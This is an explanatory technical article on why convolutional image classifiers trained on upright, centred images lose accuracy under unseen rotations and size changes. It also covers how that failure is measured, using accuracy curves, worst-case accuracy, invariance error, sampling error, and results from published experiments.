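# Why convolutional networks trained on centred images fail under unseen rotation and scaling, and how the failure is measured

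## Why convolution handles shifts but not rotation or scaling, and how failure is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. For most of the 2010s, people usually built classifiers as convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers whose numerical weights are learned from labelled examples. These networks can still classify an object that is slightly further left or right than usual. But their accuracy often collapses when the same object is upside down or a quarter of its usual size, if the training images included no similar rotations or size changes.

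Part of the explanation is that objects in the common training collections mostly stand upright near the middle of the frame and fill a similar share of it. Distribution shift occurs when test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs. A rotated or resized test set is a clean case, because the objects and their correct labels stay the same and only the geometry changes. Rotation here means in-plane rotation, which turns the flat image about a point, usually its centre. Turning the object itself in three dimensions is a different problem, because it brings new sides into view. The scale factor is the size of the object in the test image divided by a stated reference size, so 2 means twice as large. An angle or scale factor is unseen if it lies outside the range in the training images, including any randomly transformed copies added during training (data augmentation).

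Convolution itself explains the rest of the failure. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose 1980 neocognitron is an ancestor of today's networks, wrote that the response of its last layer was not affected by a shift of the pattern or by a slight change in its shape or size. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) quotes the passage as an early statement of what people hoped convolution would achieve. The arithmetic of convolution supports the claim about shifts, under some conditions, but it does not support the claim about size or a similar claim about rotation.

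### From pixels to a label

A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights called filters, often 3 by 3. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation at the next position, with the same weights. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter. One layer applies many filters, and a nonlinear step usually replaces every negative value in the resulting maps with zero before the next layer takes them as input.

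Pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each small neighbourhood with its maximum or average. Many networks apply global average pooling before the final classification layer, which reduces each map to a single number. The classification layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training on upright images fits the weights of this last layer to the feature values that upright images produce. If a rotation changes those values, the network still applies the same weights, even though they were not fitted to the new values.

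### Why shifts are harmless

Write Φ for a network, or for some part of one, and T for a transformation of the image x. Two properties matter:

```
invariance:     Φ(T x) = Φ(x)
equivariance:   Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)
```

Invariance means that the output stays the same when the image is transformed. Equivariance means that the output changes in a predictable way, through a transformation T′ that does not depend on the image. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Some authors call equivariance "covariance", as Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) do in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*. A classifier needs invariance at the end, but Cohen and Welling (2016) argue in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that equivariance is more useful in the earlier layers. If every feature there were invariant, later layers could not tell whether the features were arranged correctly, for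 example with two eyes above a mouth.

Let f(y) be the brightness of the image at position y, and w the filter. The layer computes the following sum (strictly a correlation, though the field calls it convolution):

```
[f ⋆ w](x) = Σ f(y) w(y − x)        summed over all positions y
```

Now shift the image by t, so that the brightness at y becomes f(y − t). Renaming the summation variable gives

```
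Σ f(y − t) w(y − x) = Σ f(y) w(y + t − x)
                    = Σ f(y) w(y − (x − t))
                    = [f ⋆ w](x − t)
```

The last line is the old feature map shifted by t, so filtering and shifting commute for any filter. The nonlinear step acts on each position separately and preserves this equivariance. Global pooling then turns equivariance into invariance because, as Azulay and Weiss point out, a sum over all positions does not depend on where the values are in the map. The argument assumes that the object stays clear of the image border and that the layers skip no positions. Most practical networks break the second condition when they subsample their maps.

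### What rotation does to a fixed filter

Let r be a rotation about the origin, so that the turned image has brightness f(r⁻¹y) at y. Cohen and Welling work through the same sum. A quarter turn maps the pixel grid onto itself, so one may substitute ry for y:

```
Σ f(r⁻¹y) w(y − x) = Σ f(y) w(ry − x)
                   = Σ f(y) w(r(y − r⁻¹x))
                   = [f ⋆ w′](r⁻¹x)        where w′(u) = w(ru)
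```

The filter w′ is w rotated by the same angle in the opposite direction. Filtering a rotated image gives the same map as filtering the original with w′ and then rotating the result. Rotating the map would be harmless by itself, but w′ generally detects a different pattern from w.

A small example makes this concrete. Take a filter for vertical edges, and a patch that is dark except for a bright right-hand column:

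```
filter            patch            patch after a quarter turn
-1   0   1        0   0   1        1   1   1
-1   0   1        0   0   1        0   0   0
-1   0   1        0   0   1        0   0   0
```

On the original patch each row contributes 1, so the response is 3. After the quarter turn the top row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 and the other rows contribute nothing, so the response is 0. As the derivation predicts, applying the backward-turned filter to the original patch gives the same result, because its top row of −1s and bottom row of 1s also produce −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. A half turn moves the bright column to the left and changes the response to −3, which the nonlinear step then replaces with 0. Turns of less than 90 degrees weaken the response without eliminating it. For brightness that rises evenly from left to right, this filter's response falls with the cosine of the angle, so 87% of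 it remains at 30 degrees and half at 60.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran this test on all 65,536 possible 4 by 4 grids of two pixel values, using the Sobel filter, which is the edge filter above with its middle row doubled. They measured how much information a coarse summary of the filtered original and the same summary of the filtered rotated copy give about each other, on a scale where 1 means that each determines the other exactly. The Sobel filter scored 1 at 180 degrees, where only the sign flips, and 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees. The Laplacian, a filter that looks the same after every quarter turn, scored 1 throughout. Filters with this symmetry avoid the problem, but they cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

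None of this proves that a convolutional network must fail on rotated images. Cohen and Welling note that if a network happens to learn rotated copies of the same filter, the stack of feature maps as a whole is equivariant even though no single map is. Photographs contain edges at many angles, so it would be no surprise to find such copies in the first layer. It is harder to see why training on upright images would produce them deeper in the network, where a filter might respond to wheels below a car body. Convolution permits the copies without supplying them. (Group convolution, the method that Cohen and Welling propose, supplies them by construction.)

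### Why filters also favour one size

The same substitution works for size if the image is treated as continuous. Enlarging the image by a factor s and then filtering it gives, up to a constant, the same result as filtering the original with a filter shrunk by s and then enlarging the output. Doubling an object's size therefore acts like halving the width of every filter in the first layer. For example, a filter for thin vertical lines whose rows are all −1, 2, −1 gives 6 when centred on a bright line one pixel wide. If the line is three pixels wide, the patch at its centre is uniformly bright and the filter gives 0.

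In deeper layers, the effect extends to whole objects. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can influence its value. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, each further layer widens this region by two pixels, so a unit in the fifth layer depends on an 11 by 11 square. A digit 10 pixels tall fits inside that square, but at scale factor 4 it is 40 pixels tall, and the unit receives only a fragment of a stroke. Jansson and Lindeberg conclude that a standard network has a preferred scale, set by its filter sizes, depth and pooling. Global average pooling also depends on scale, because a texture that covers four times the area contributes about four times as much to the average.

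### Scores based on correct answers

In the most common measurement, a sweep, the experimenter rotates the whole test set by one angle, records the accuracy, and repeats this for the next angle. Plotting accuracy against angle or scale factor gives the accuracy curve, which shows where a network fails. The mean over the sweep summarises the curve in one number, but it depends on the angles chosen, so the means from a sweep of −30 to 30 degrees and a sweep of the full circle are not comparable.

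Worst-case accuracy asks for more. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every transformation in a stated set, so a single failure anywhere in the set disqualifies an image. The difference can be very large, as three images at three angles show:

| Image | 0° | 30° | 60° | Correct at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | no |
| B | right | wrong | right | no |
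| C | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The accuracy curve is flat at 67%, and worst-case accuracy is 0. If image A had failed at all three angles and the others at none, the curve would be identical, but worst-case accuracy would be 67%. The curve therefore cannot show whether a network fails on the same few images at every angle or on different images at different angles. It only bounds worst-case accuracy, which is at most the lowest point of the curve and at least 100% minus the sum of the error rates at all the angles. For a long sweep, this lower bound is usually zero or negative, and so uninformative.

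In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) reported three of these numbers for rotations in steps of one degree. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, a network with standard training scored 93.98% on upright images, 40.06% on average over all the rotations and 1.31% in the worst case. On HAM10000, a set of close-up images of skin lesions, the figures were 93.82%, 91.73% and 82.52%. A skin lesion has no natural upright position, so the training images plausibly already covered most orientations. This suggests that the failure depends on the training images as well as on convolution.

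Worst-case accuracy depends on the set of transformations considered. Adding angles to the set can lower this accuracy but never raise it, and testing only a sample of the set can overestimate it.

### Scores based on changes in the output

Accuracy requires correct labels and mixes correctness with stability. The rate of prediction change measures only stability. Azulay and Weiss define it as the probability that the top-ranked class differs between an image and its transformed copy. They pair it with the mean absolute change in the probability of the class that ranked first before the transformation, to rule out that the label changes only because two classes were nearly tied. Neither number measures correctness. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has a prediction-change rate of zero, even though it is wrong on every image of something else.

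Invariance error is a finer measure of the same kind. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, use two versions, each summed over images and transformations. With p for the predicted probabilities and z for the logits, they are

```
error on probabilities:   KL( p(x) ‖ p(Tx) )
error on logits:          ½ ‖ z(x) − z(Tx) ‖²
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The logit version is stricter, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. If a rotation moves the logits of a two-class network from (5, 3) to (7, 5), the probabilities stay the same, so the KL error is 0, but the logit error is 4.

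Their results show that a network's accuracy can be a poor guide to its invariance. They trained fully connected networks, which have no convolution, on handwritten digits in four orientations. A network that learned from rotated copies reached 94.0% accuracy with a logit error of 98.6, while one with the invariance built into its first layer reached 94.6% with a logit error of 0. A third network, trained with a penalty on logit error, reduced that error to 0.02, but its accuracy fell to 87.9%.

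The same idea applies to features inside the network. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, record a feature's value for many images under many transformations and calculate two variances. The first is the variance across transformations of the same image, averaged over images. The second is the variance across images under the same transformation, averaged over transformations. The ratio of the first to the second is 0 for an invariant feature. A ratio of 1 means that transforming an image changes the feature's value about as much as replacing the image with another.

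Equivariance is harder to score. The direct error, ‖Φ(Tx) − T′Φ(x)‖², cannot be computed without T′, which is often unknown inside a trained network. Schlesinger and colleagues use the Sobel filter to show the effect of guessing T′ wrongly. If one assumes that the feature map simply rotates with the image, the error at 180 degrees is large, even though the only difference is a predictable flip in sign. Scoring the final outputs avoids this problem but gives less information. Lin, Farrahi and Cai argue in *SEIS* (2026) that such scores cannot distinguish a network that has discarded the image's geometry from one that still holds it in another form.

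### What else changes when an image turns or shrinks

A drop in accuracy at 45 degrees is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test image differs from the original in more than orientation.

After any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, and software has to estimate the brightness there. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs the image. Even ideal software would lose some detail, because a square pixel grid can hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows and columns. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) explains that a 45-degree turn moves detail from the diagonals to the rows and columns, where the grid is too coarse for it. Unless a filter removes that detail, it reappears as a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. The new diagonals, meanwhile,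 lack the finest detail they could hold. The choice of interpolation method also matters in practice. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) compares nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, and finds that even a procedure that provably removes rotation from continuous images remains vulnerable to interpolation effects on real ones. *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (2023) takes the precaution of rotating every test image exactly once, by a random angle, to avoid comparing blurred images with untouched ones.

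Rotating a square image also leaves the corners of its frame empty. After a 45-degree turn in a frame of the image's own size, about 17% of the frame has no content, and an equal share of the original falls outside it. Padding fills the gap, usually with black pixels, and a network may react to the black triangles instead of the turned object. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black padding and tested with mirrored padding, or the reverse. They also trained and tested networks on images placed on a larger black canvas before rotation, so that nothing was cropped. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worst-case accuracy over rotations of up to 30 degrees was 24% with the canvas and 45% without it, so cropping cannot explain the failure they measured.

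A third option is to crop out the border. *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* rotates images of 64 by 64 pixels, then crops them to the central 44 by 44. The largest central square that stays inside the image at every angle has a side of 64/√2, or about 45 pixels, so the crop contains no black corners. Cropping may still leave a trace of the angle. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to predict the rotation of photographs and found that some relied on the 8 by 8 block grid of JPEG compression, which rotates with the image. Compressing each image again after rotation suppressed this shortcut.

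Resizing an image also loses information. Shrinking a 32 by 32 image to half its width and height leaves 256 of its 1,024 pixels, and some objects become unrecognisable to anyone. Enlarging adds no detail and pushes the edges of the object out of the frame. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore limit their claims about unseen sizes to tests with sufficient resolution and no boundary effects. A scale factor of 1 may also not be the size that the network saw most in training. Standard training on ImageNet cuts out a random part of each photograph, between 8 and 100% of its area, and enlarges it to fill the frame. According to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), the training crop keeps 54% of the area on average, whereas the usual test crop keeps about 77%. Objects therefore look smaller in testing than in training, even before the test images are rescaled.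 *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) puts the ratio of apparent object size in testing to that in training at about 0.80 in its worked example.

Rotation can change the correct answer. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a network that labels it 9 is correct but is scored as wrong. Moskalev and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their rotation tests for this reason.

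## Training on upright images and testing at every angle

A 6 that turns into a 9 is a rare case. Most images keep their label when they turn, so an experimenter can rotate an ordinary test set and count the correct answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on upright images. Random rotation has to stay out of the augmentation, and so do combined horizontal and vertical flips, because the two flips together make a half turn.
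2. Pick the final weights with upright validation images, so that no rotated image has influenced the network.
3. Run the sweep over angles, with the same weights and the same test images throughout, and plot the accuracy curve.

The digit experiment in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) follows this design, with 5,000 upright training digits per class and 10,000 test digits at each of six angles between 15 and 90 degrees. The digits are synthetic, which guarantees that no training digit was already tilted. Rotation can also leave an image with empty corners. In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) therefore replace everything outside a centred disc with the dataset's mean value when their test includes 45-degree turns. They do this to both upright and rotated images, so the border looks the same at every angle.

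### Why rotated MNIST is a different test

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and many papers report results on "rotated MNIST". The name usually refers to a dataset from *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures* (Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues, 2007). They rotated each digit by a random angle from the full circle, in all 10,000 training images as well as the 2,000 validation and 50,000 test images. *TI-POOLING* (2016) described it as the most common MNIST variant for validating rotation-invariant methods, and reported an error of 1.2% on it.

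A score like that shows that a network can learn digits in all orientations from a fairly small training set. It doesn't measure performance on unseen angles, because the training set covers the full range. An ordinary convolutional network can do well when trained on this dataset but fail badly on upside-down digits when trained only on upright ones.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) comes closer, using a second dataset with the same name. It trains networks on digits at five of six fixed angles from 0 to 75 degrees and tests them on the sixth. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 99% when the withheld angle was 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, 95.6% when it was 0 and 96.7% when it was 75. The two lower scores are for the end angles, which have training angles on only one side. Every withheld angle is 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, so even these tests are mild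 compared with a half turn after upright training.

### Upright and rotated training compared

In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) tested two small architectures, SimpleConv and AllConvolutional, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network once on upright images and once on images rotated by random angles from the full circle, then tested both versions on upright and randomly rotated images. SimpleConv has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer. AllConvolutional uses only convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling.

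On MNIST, the networks with upright training lost about 55 points when the test digits were turned, which left them at roughly 40%. The networks with rotated training lost only 1 to 2 points on upright digits. (The group decided when to stop training by watching test accuracy, which flatters all the scores a little, but by nowhere near 55 points.)

The 40% is an average over the whole circle, so it doesn't show how accuracy varies with angle. If a network gets 99% of digits right within 30 degrees of upright on either side, that sixth of the circle contributes 16.5 points to the average. Accuracy over the other five sixths would then have to average only about 28%.

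Results from 2026 fit this picture. Luu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network with four blocks on upright images from five datasets, and reported its accuracy on upright images and its average over all four quarter turns, upright included. Subtracting the upright part gives the average over the three unseen turns:

| Dataset | Content | Upright | 90°, 180° and 270° | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
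| MNIST | digits | 99.2% | 24.5% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 91.1% | 15.7% | 10% |
| KMNIST | Japanese characters | 93.9% | 15.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs | 79.9% | 35.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs | 49.5% | 23.9% | 1% |

The two papers disagree about whether the fall is larger on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Quiroga and colleagues saw a larger fall on CIFAR-10, and suggested that photographs contain fewer naturally symmetric objects than digits do. In the table, the fall is 75 points on MNIST and 44 on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the choice of angles. Turning a CIFAR-10 photograph by a random angle blurs it and cuts off its corners, whereas MNIST digits have a black margin that makes cropping harmless. Quarter turns neither blur nor crop the image. Some of the fall on randomly turned photographs may therefore come from lost image content rather than orientation.

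Training on rotated images can reduce accuracy more on other datasets than it does on MNIST. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, added random quarter turns to the training of ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network, on nine image datasets. Without pretraining, the network's accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points. The drop was under 1 point on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and almost 15 points on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects. MNIST, with ten simple classes and thousands of examples of each, is probably close to the best case.

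### Which layers have to change

Quiroga and colleagues also asked where in the network the failure arises. They copied a network trained on upright images and retrained only some of the copy's layers on rotated images, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the early layers had destroyed the information needed to recognise a rotated digit, retraining the later layers could not restore accuracy.

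Retraining a single layer near the end recovered much of the accuracy, more than retraining an early layer did. So the early layers still produce usable features for rotated digits, and much of the error comes from how later layers combine them. This matches the earlier explanation that training fits the final weights to the feature values that upright images produce.

However, retraining only the last layer worked less well than retraining the one before it. The authors suspect that SimpleConv's first fully connected layer has already discarded some of the information. AllConvolutional's last layer only takes weighted sums of the feature maps at each position, which is probably too simple to undo the effect of rotation. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but with lower accuracy.

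The paper suggests that either upright training happens to produce early filters that are rotated copies of one another, or such copies matter less for classification than people assume. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a retrained layer with thousands of weights can learn new combinations of almost any features that still carry information.

### Faces from 15 to 345 degrees

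Srivastava and Grill-Spector (2018) show the curve's shape more clearly in *The Effect of Learning Strategy versus Inherent Architecture Properties*. They trained networks to recognise 101 people from greyscale photographs. Each person had 15 photographs, each with the head turned to the side at a different angle, up to 105 degrees. The networks trained on twelve of these and were tested on the other three, all with the head vertical in the frame. They then rotated the test photographs in the image plane by eleven angles from 15 to 345 degrees.

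They compared seven networks, including AlexNet (2012) and two ResNets, a later design in which some connections skip layers. They trained six of the seven in three ways. The first version started from random weights, the second started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and adjusted all of them on the faces, and the third trained only a new last layer on the faces. Accuracy on unrotated test faces was above 90% in most cases.

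Accuracy fell steeply over roughly the first 50 degrees in either direction and then levelled off. Exactly where it levelled off is uncertain, because the tests included 30 and 60 degrees but no angle in between. The plateau suggests that the features tied to upright faces have stopped working by about 60 degrees, and that whatever still works at that angle hardly depends on rotation. If tolerance instead declined gradually with rotation, accuracy would keep falling until 180 degrees.

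According to the abstract, pretraining on a large, varied image collection contributed most to invariance overall, but the detailed results are mixed. Pretraining helped a great deal with shifted faces, made little difference to resized ones and did harm at reduced resolution. For rotation, the paper emphasises architecture instead, because among networks trained from random weights, the two ResNets did distinctly better than the others.

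AlexNet's pretrained first-layer filters were clear edge detectors at many orientations, and training on faces barely changed them. Filters learned from upright faces alone were noisy, and only some showed a faint orientation. So a varied set of photographs produces rotated copies of edge filters in the first layer, while a narrow set may not. If the pretrained networks' accuracy still falls steeply on rotated images, these copies are not enough to prevent it.

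### What a plateau above chance means

With 101 people, guessing would be right about 1% of the time, and with ten digits 10%. It is tempting to treat any accuracy above that level as partial rotation invariance. But the accuracy at angle θ is a weighted average over classes,

```
accuracy(θ) = Σ  (share of class c in the test set) × (accuracy on class c at θ)
```

and a few easy classes can hold it up. A 0 looks much the same at any angle, and a plain 1 or 8 looks much the same upside down. A network that recognised only these three digits after a half turn, and got every other digit wrong, would score 30%. Quiroga and colleagues give this kind of symmetry as one reason for the 40% that remained in their experiment. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) offers direct evidence. After training on digits turned by 90 and 270 degrees, an ordinary network did a decent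 job on upright 0s and struggled with all the other digits.

Symmetric shapes cannot explain all the accuracy that remains after rotation. The network in *GC-LIF* kept almost half of its upright accuracy on CIFAR-100, where few of the hundred classes look the same upside down. Some cues survive rotation in any photograph. A quarter turn does not change an image's colours, so a blue background still favours sharks over foxes. Overall brightness and hair shade could help in the same way in the face experiment. A classifier given only the pixel values, without their positions, would be equally accurate at every angle and might well beat chance. It would be a stricter baseline than guessing, since only accuracy above its level would be evidence that a network recognises rotated shapes.

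Chance is not a lower limit either. A network that consistently mistakes one class for another scores below it.

### Twelve angles on 68 images

In *S2P-Net*, a project for a youth science competition, Heruth (2026) tested rotations around the full circle in steps of 30 degrees. The task was to sort photographs of four kinds of industrial part: hexagonal nuts, electrical connectors, round washers and cube faces. Training used three photographs per class, with random changes of brightness, size and position but no rotation. The other 68 photographs formed the test set.

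The baseline was an ordinary convolutional network with 2.1 million weights. Heruth's own design, S2P-Net, samples the image along circles around its centre. Rotating the object then only shifts the values along each circle. The network splits the values on each circle into waves of different frequencies and keeps the strength of each wave, which a shift does not affect, and drops its position. A small classifier with 6,564 weights does the rest. (Spacing the circles logarithmically extends the idea to changes of size.) The accuracies, in per cent, were:

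| Angle | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° | 210° | 240° | 270° | 300° | 330° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.7 | 89.7 | 76.5 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| S2P-Net | 72.1 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The convolutional network's accuracy falls without levelling off until 180 degrees, where it is below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, and then rises again. When Heruth trained both networks on about 62 photographs with random rotation, each classified all 18 remaining test images correctly at all twelve angles.

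How precise are these numbers? If a network's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n randomly drawn test images varies around p with a standard error of

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

at 180°:   √(0.191 × 0.809 / 68) = 0.048
at 0°:     √(0.897 × 0.103 / 68) = 0.037
```

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the true accuracy at 180 degrees plausibly lies between 10 and 28%. That range includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the data do not show that the network was worse than guessing. They do show that accuracy collapsed, falling 70.6 points between 0 and 180 degrees, more than ten times the standard error of that difference. The small differences between angles are not large enough to interpret. For example, the accuracies of 73.5% at 300 degrees and 76.5% at 330 degrees differ by only two correct images, 50 versus 52.

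The low point, at a half turn, is also odd because washers, hexagonal nuts and square faces all map onto themselves under that rotation. These three classes make up 51 of the 68 test images, and a half turn needs no interpolation. Yet the network got only 13 images right, so it failed on at least 38 objects whose outline had hardly changed. Heruth comments that such a network has learned "which way is up", but a washer has no upright position. Perhaps the network relied on shadows or highlights, which move to the other side when the photograph is turned. With twelve training photographs, it had little chance to learn to ignore lighting. The experiment is good evidence that a convolutional network can depend heavily on the orientation of its training images, but weak evidence about how it recognises shapes.

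### How many test images a claim about one angle needs

Sampling error matters most when someone reads a particular angle off the curve, such as the angle at which one network overtakes another. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) describe a mistake of this kind in their own work in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, a conference paper released in November 2026. They rotate point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, in three dimensions, but the same statistics apply to flat images.

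One study compared RIConv++, a network with built-in rotation invariance, with five standard networks trained on many rotations. It tested them through a full circle in 10-degree steps about each of four axes. An early version with 30 test objects seemed to show that the standard networks matched RIConv++ at small angles but fell behind beyond a crossover angle, which was between 10 and 110 degrees depending on the axis. But with only 30 objects, a single object changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and the standard error at each angle was between 3 and 8 points.

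The authors repeated the sweep with 300 objects, which reduced the standard error to between 1.5 and 2.4 points, and the crossovers disappeared. For example, the standard network PointNet++ was 10.3 points behind RIConv++ without rotation, and 6.7 to 13.3 points behind at every angle on every axis. Rotation did not cause the gap, and the authors withdrew the crossover angles.

The formula gives the precision to expect from a test set of a given size. Near 50% accuracy, where the error is largest, it yields:

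| Test items per angle | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (first point-cloud sweep) | 9.1 points | ± 18 points |
| 68 (S2P-Net) | 6.1 points | ± 12 points |
| 300 (second point-cloud sweep) | 2.9 points | ± 6 points |
| 10,000 (synthetic digits) | 0.5 points | ± 1 point |

A few dozen images are enough to show a 50-point drop in accuracy. Locating a bend in the accuracy curve to within 10 degrees may require detecting a 5-point difference between neighbouring angles, which takes at least several hundred images.

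Testing the same images at every angle makes a change in accuracy easier to detect, provided the analysis compares the results image by image. Suppose that 240 of 300 images are correct at 30 degrees and 225 at 40 degrees, a fall of 5 points. If the analysis treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, and the fall could easily be noise. But if 20 images went from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right, a paired analysis gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and the fall is about three times as large as its error.

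Searching for the first angle at which an effect appears increases the risk of a false finding, because each angle tested is another chance for noise to produce the effect. If the errors at twelve angles were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one 95% interval missed the true value.

None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. Heruth trained each network once for the rotation sweep and acknowledges that another run could shift the values. Luu and colleagues trained their plain network on upright MNIST digits four times with different random seeds. Mean accuracy was 99.2% on upright test digits, with a 95% interval of ± 0.3 points, and 41.0% when averaged over eight orientations 45 degrees apart, with an interval of ± 15.1 points. The test set had 10,000 digits, so sampling error explains almost none of the wider interval. Networks with nearly the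 same accuracy on upright digits can differ widely on rotated ones, presumably because training on upright digits doesn't constrain how they classify rotated ones. Measuring this variation requires repeated training runs.

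## Training at one size and testing from half size to eight times

Rotation angles repeat after a full circle, but sizes have no natural limit. A digit becomes a dot if it shrinks far enough and no longer fits in the frame if it grows far enough. MNIST images leave little room to resize the digits in either direction, because they are only 28 by 28 pixels and the digits fill most of the height. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore built a version called MNIST Large Scale, which shows each digit at sizes from half to eight times the original in a larger frame of 112 by 112 pixels.

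### One digit at seventeen sizes

To make an image, they resize the original digit with bicubic interpolation, then add a black border or crop the result to fit the frame. Enlarging a 28-pixel image by a factor of eight makes the strokes ragged, so they smooth the image with a blur whose width grows with the scale factor, then sharpen the edges with a curve that pushes grey values towards black or white. Training uses 50,000 digits and testing 10,000.

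The test sizes run from 1/2 to 8, and each is about 19% larger than the one before. (Steps this large cannot reveal finer instabilities, such as predictions that change when an image is resized by one pixel.)

At size 4 the original image exactly fills the new frame. MNIST digits have a margin around them, so most stay complete up to a size of about 5.7. Beyond that, the frame cuts off parts of the strokes. A network can therefore misclassify a digit at size 8 either because it doesn't generalise to large digits or because the visible strokes no longer identify the digit. Between sizes 1/2 and 4, only a failure to generalise is a plausible explanation, because the best networks described below average about 99% accuracy there.

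### A standard network away from its training size

The baseline was a standard network with eight convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters and about 90,000 parameters. Jansson and Lindeberg made it this deep because a shallow network could not have recognised the largest digits. Every second layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, so receptive fields reach 61 pixels by the eighth layer, compared with only 13 by the fourth.

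They trained this network separately at sizes 1, 2 and 4, with three random seeds for each size. Accuracy was high at the training size but dropped sharply once the test size differed from it by more than a factor of about 1.4.

The paper gives average accuracies over several ranges of sizes. Because the ranges overlap, subtraction recovers the accuracy at some individual sizes. For the network trained at size 1:

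```
sizes 1/2 to 4:    13 test sizes, mean 61.46%
sizes 4 to 8:       5 test sizes, mean 11.85%
sizes 1/2 to 8:    17 test sizes, mean 49.64%

The first two ranges both include size 4, so

accuracy at size 4 = 13 × 61.46 + 5 × 11.85 − 17 × 49.64 ≈ 14%
```

The same method gives the other entries:

| Training size | Accuracy at size 1 | Accuracy at size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 14% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% |
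| 4 | 14% | 99% |
| 1 to 4, mixed | 99% | 98% |

The 14% accuracy in the first row is close to the 10% or so that guessing would give. Missing information can't explain this, because a digit at size 4 is complete and has plenty of pixels. Large digits aren't simply harder either, because the network trained at size 4 does just as badly on digits of size 1.

### Training on a range of sizes

The last row of the table suggests that varying the size of the training digits would help. It does help within the training range, where a network trained on random sizes between 1 and 4 averaged 99.09%.

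Jansson and Lindeberg tested whether a network trained on a range of sizes learns that size does not affect the label and can therefore extrapolate to other sizes. They trained one network on sizes from 1 to 2 and another on sizes from 2 to 4. Neither did better outside its range than networks trained at a single size.

Subtraction also gives averages for the network trained on sizes 1 to 4. On the four test sizes below 1, it averaged 85.6% and the network trained only at size 1 averaged 85.5%, so the fourfold range of training sizes gave no benefit on digits slightly smaller than the smallest in training. On the four test sizes above 4, it averaged 68%, while the network trained only at size 4 averaged 78%. The mixed-size network may have done worse there because its 50,000 training images were spread over the whole range, leaving fewer close to size 4.

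*Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) explains this lack of extrapolation by noting that a convolutional network has to learn different filters for different sizes. Training on sizes 1 to 4 favours filters that work at those sizes and does not push the network to form others for size 8. Augmentation therefore has to cover every size the network will meet in use. In *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Lindeberg (2020) argues that this is feasible for scale factors fairly close to 1, but impossible or at least very inefficient over wide ranges, because one uniform network would have to represent many very fine and many very coarse structures.

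### One small network applied to many copies

A scale-channel network avoids learning each size separately. It works in three steps:

1. Make several copies of the input image, each resized by a different factor.
2. Apply the same small network, with the same weights, to every copy. Each copy and its run of the network form one scale channel.
3. For each class, take the maximum or the average of the logits over all channels, and predict the class with the highest result.

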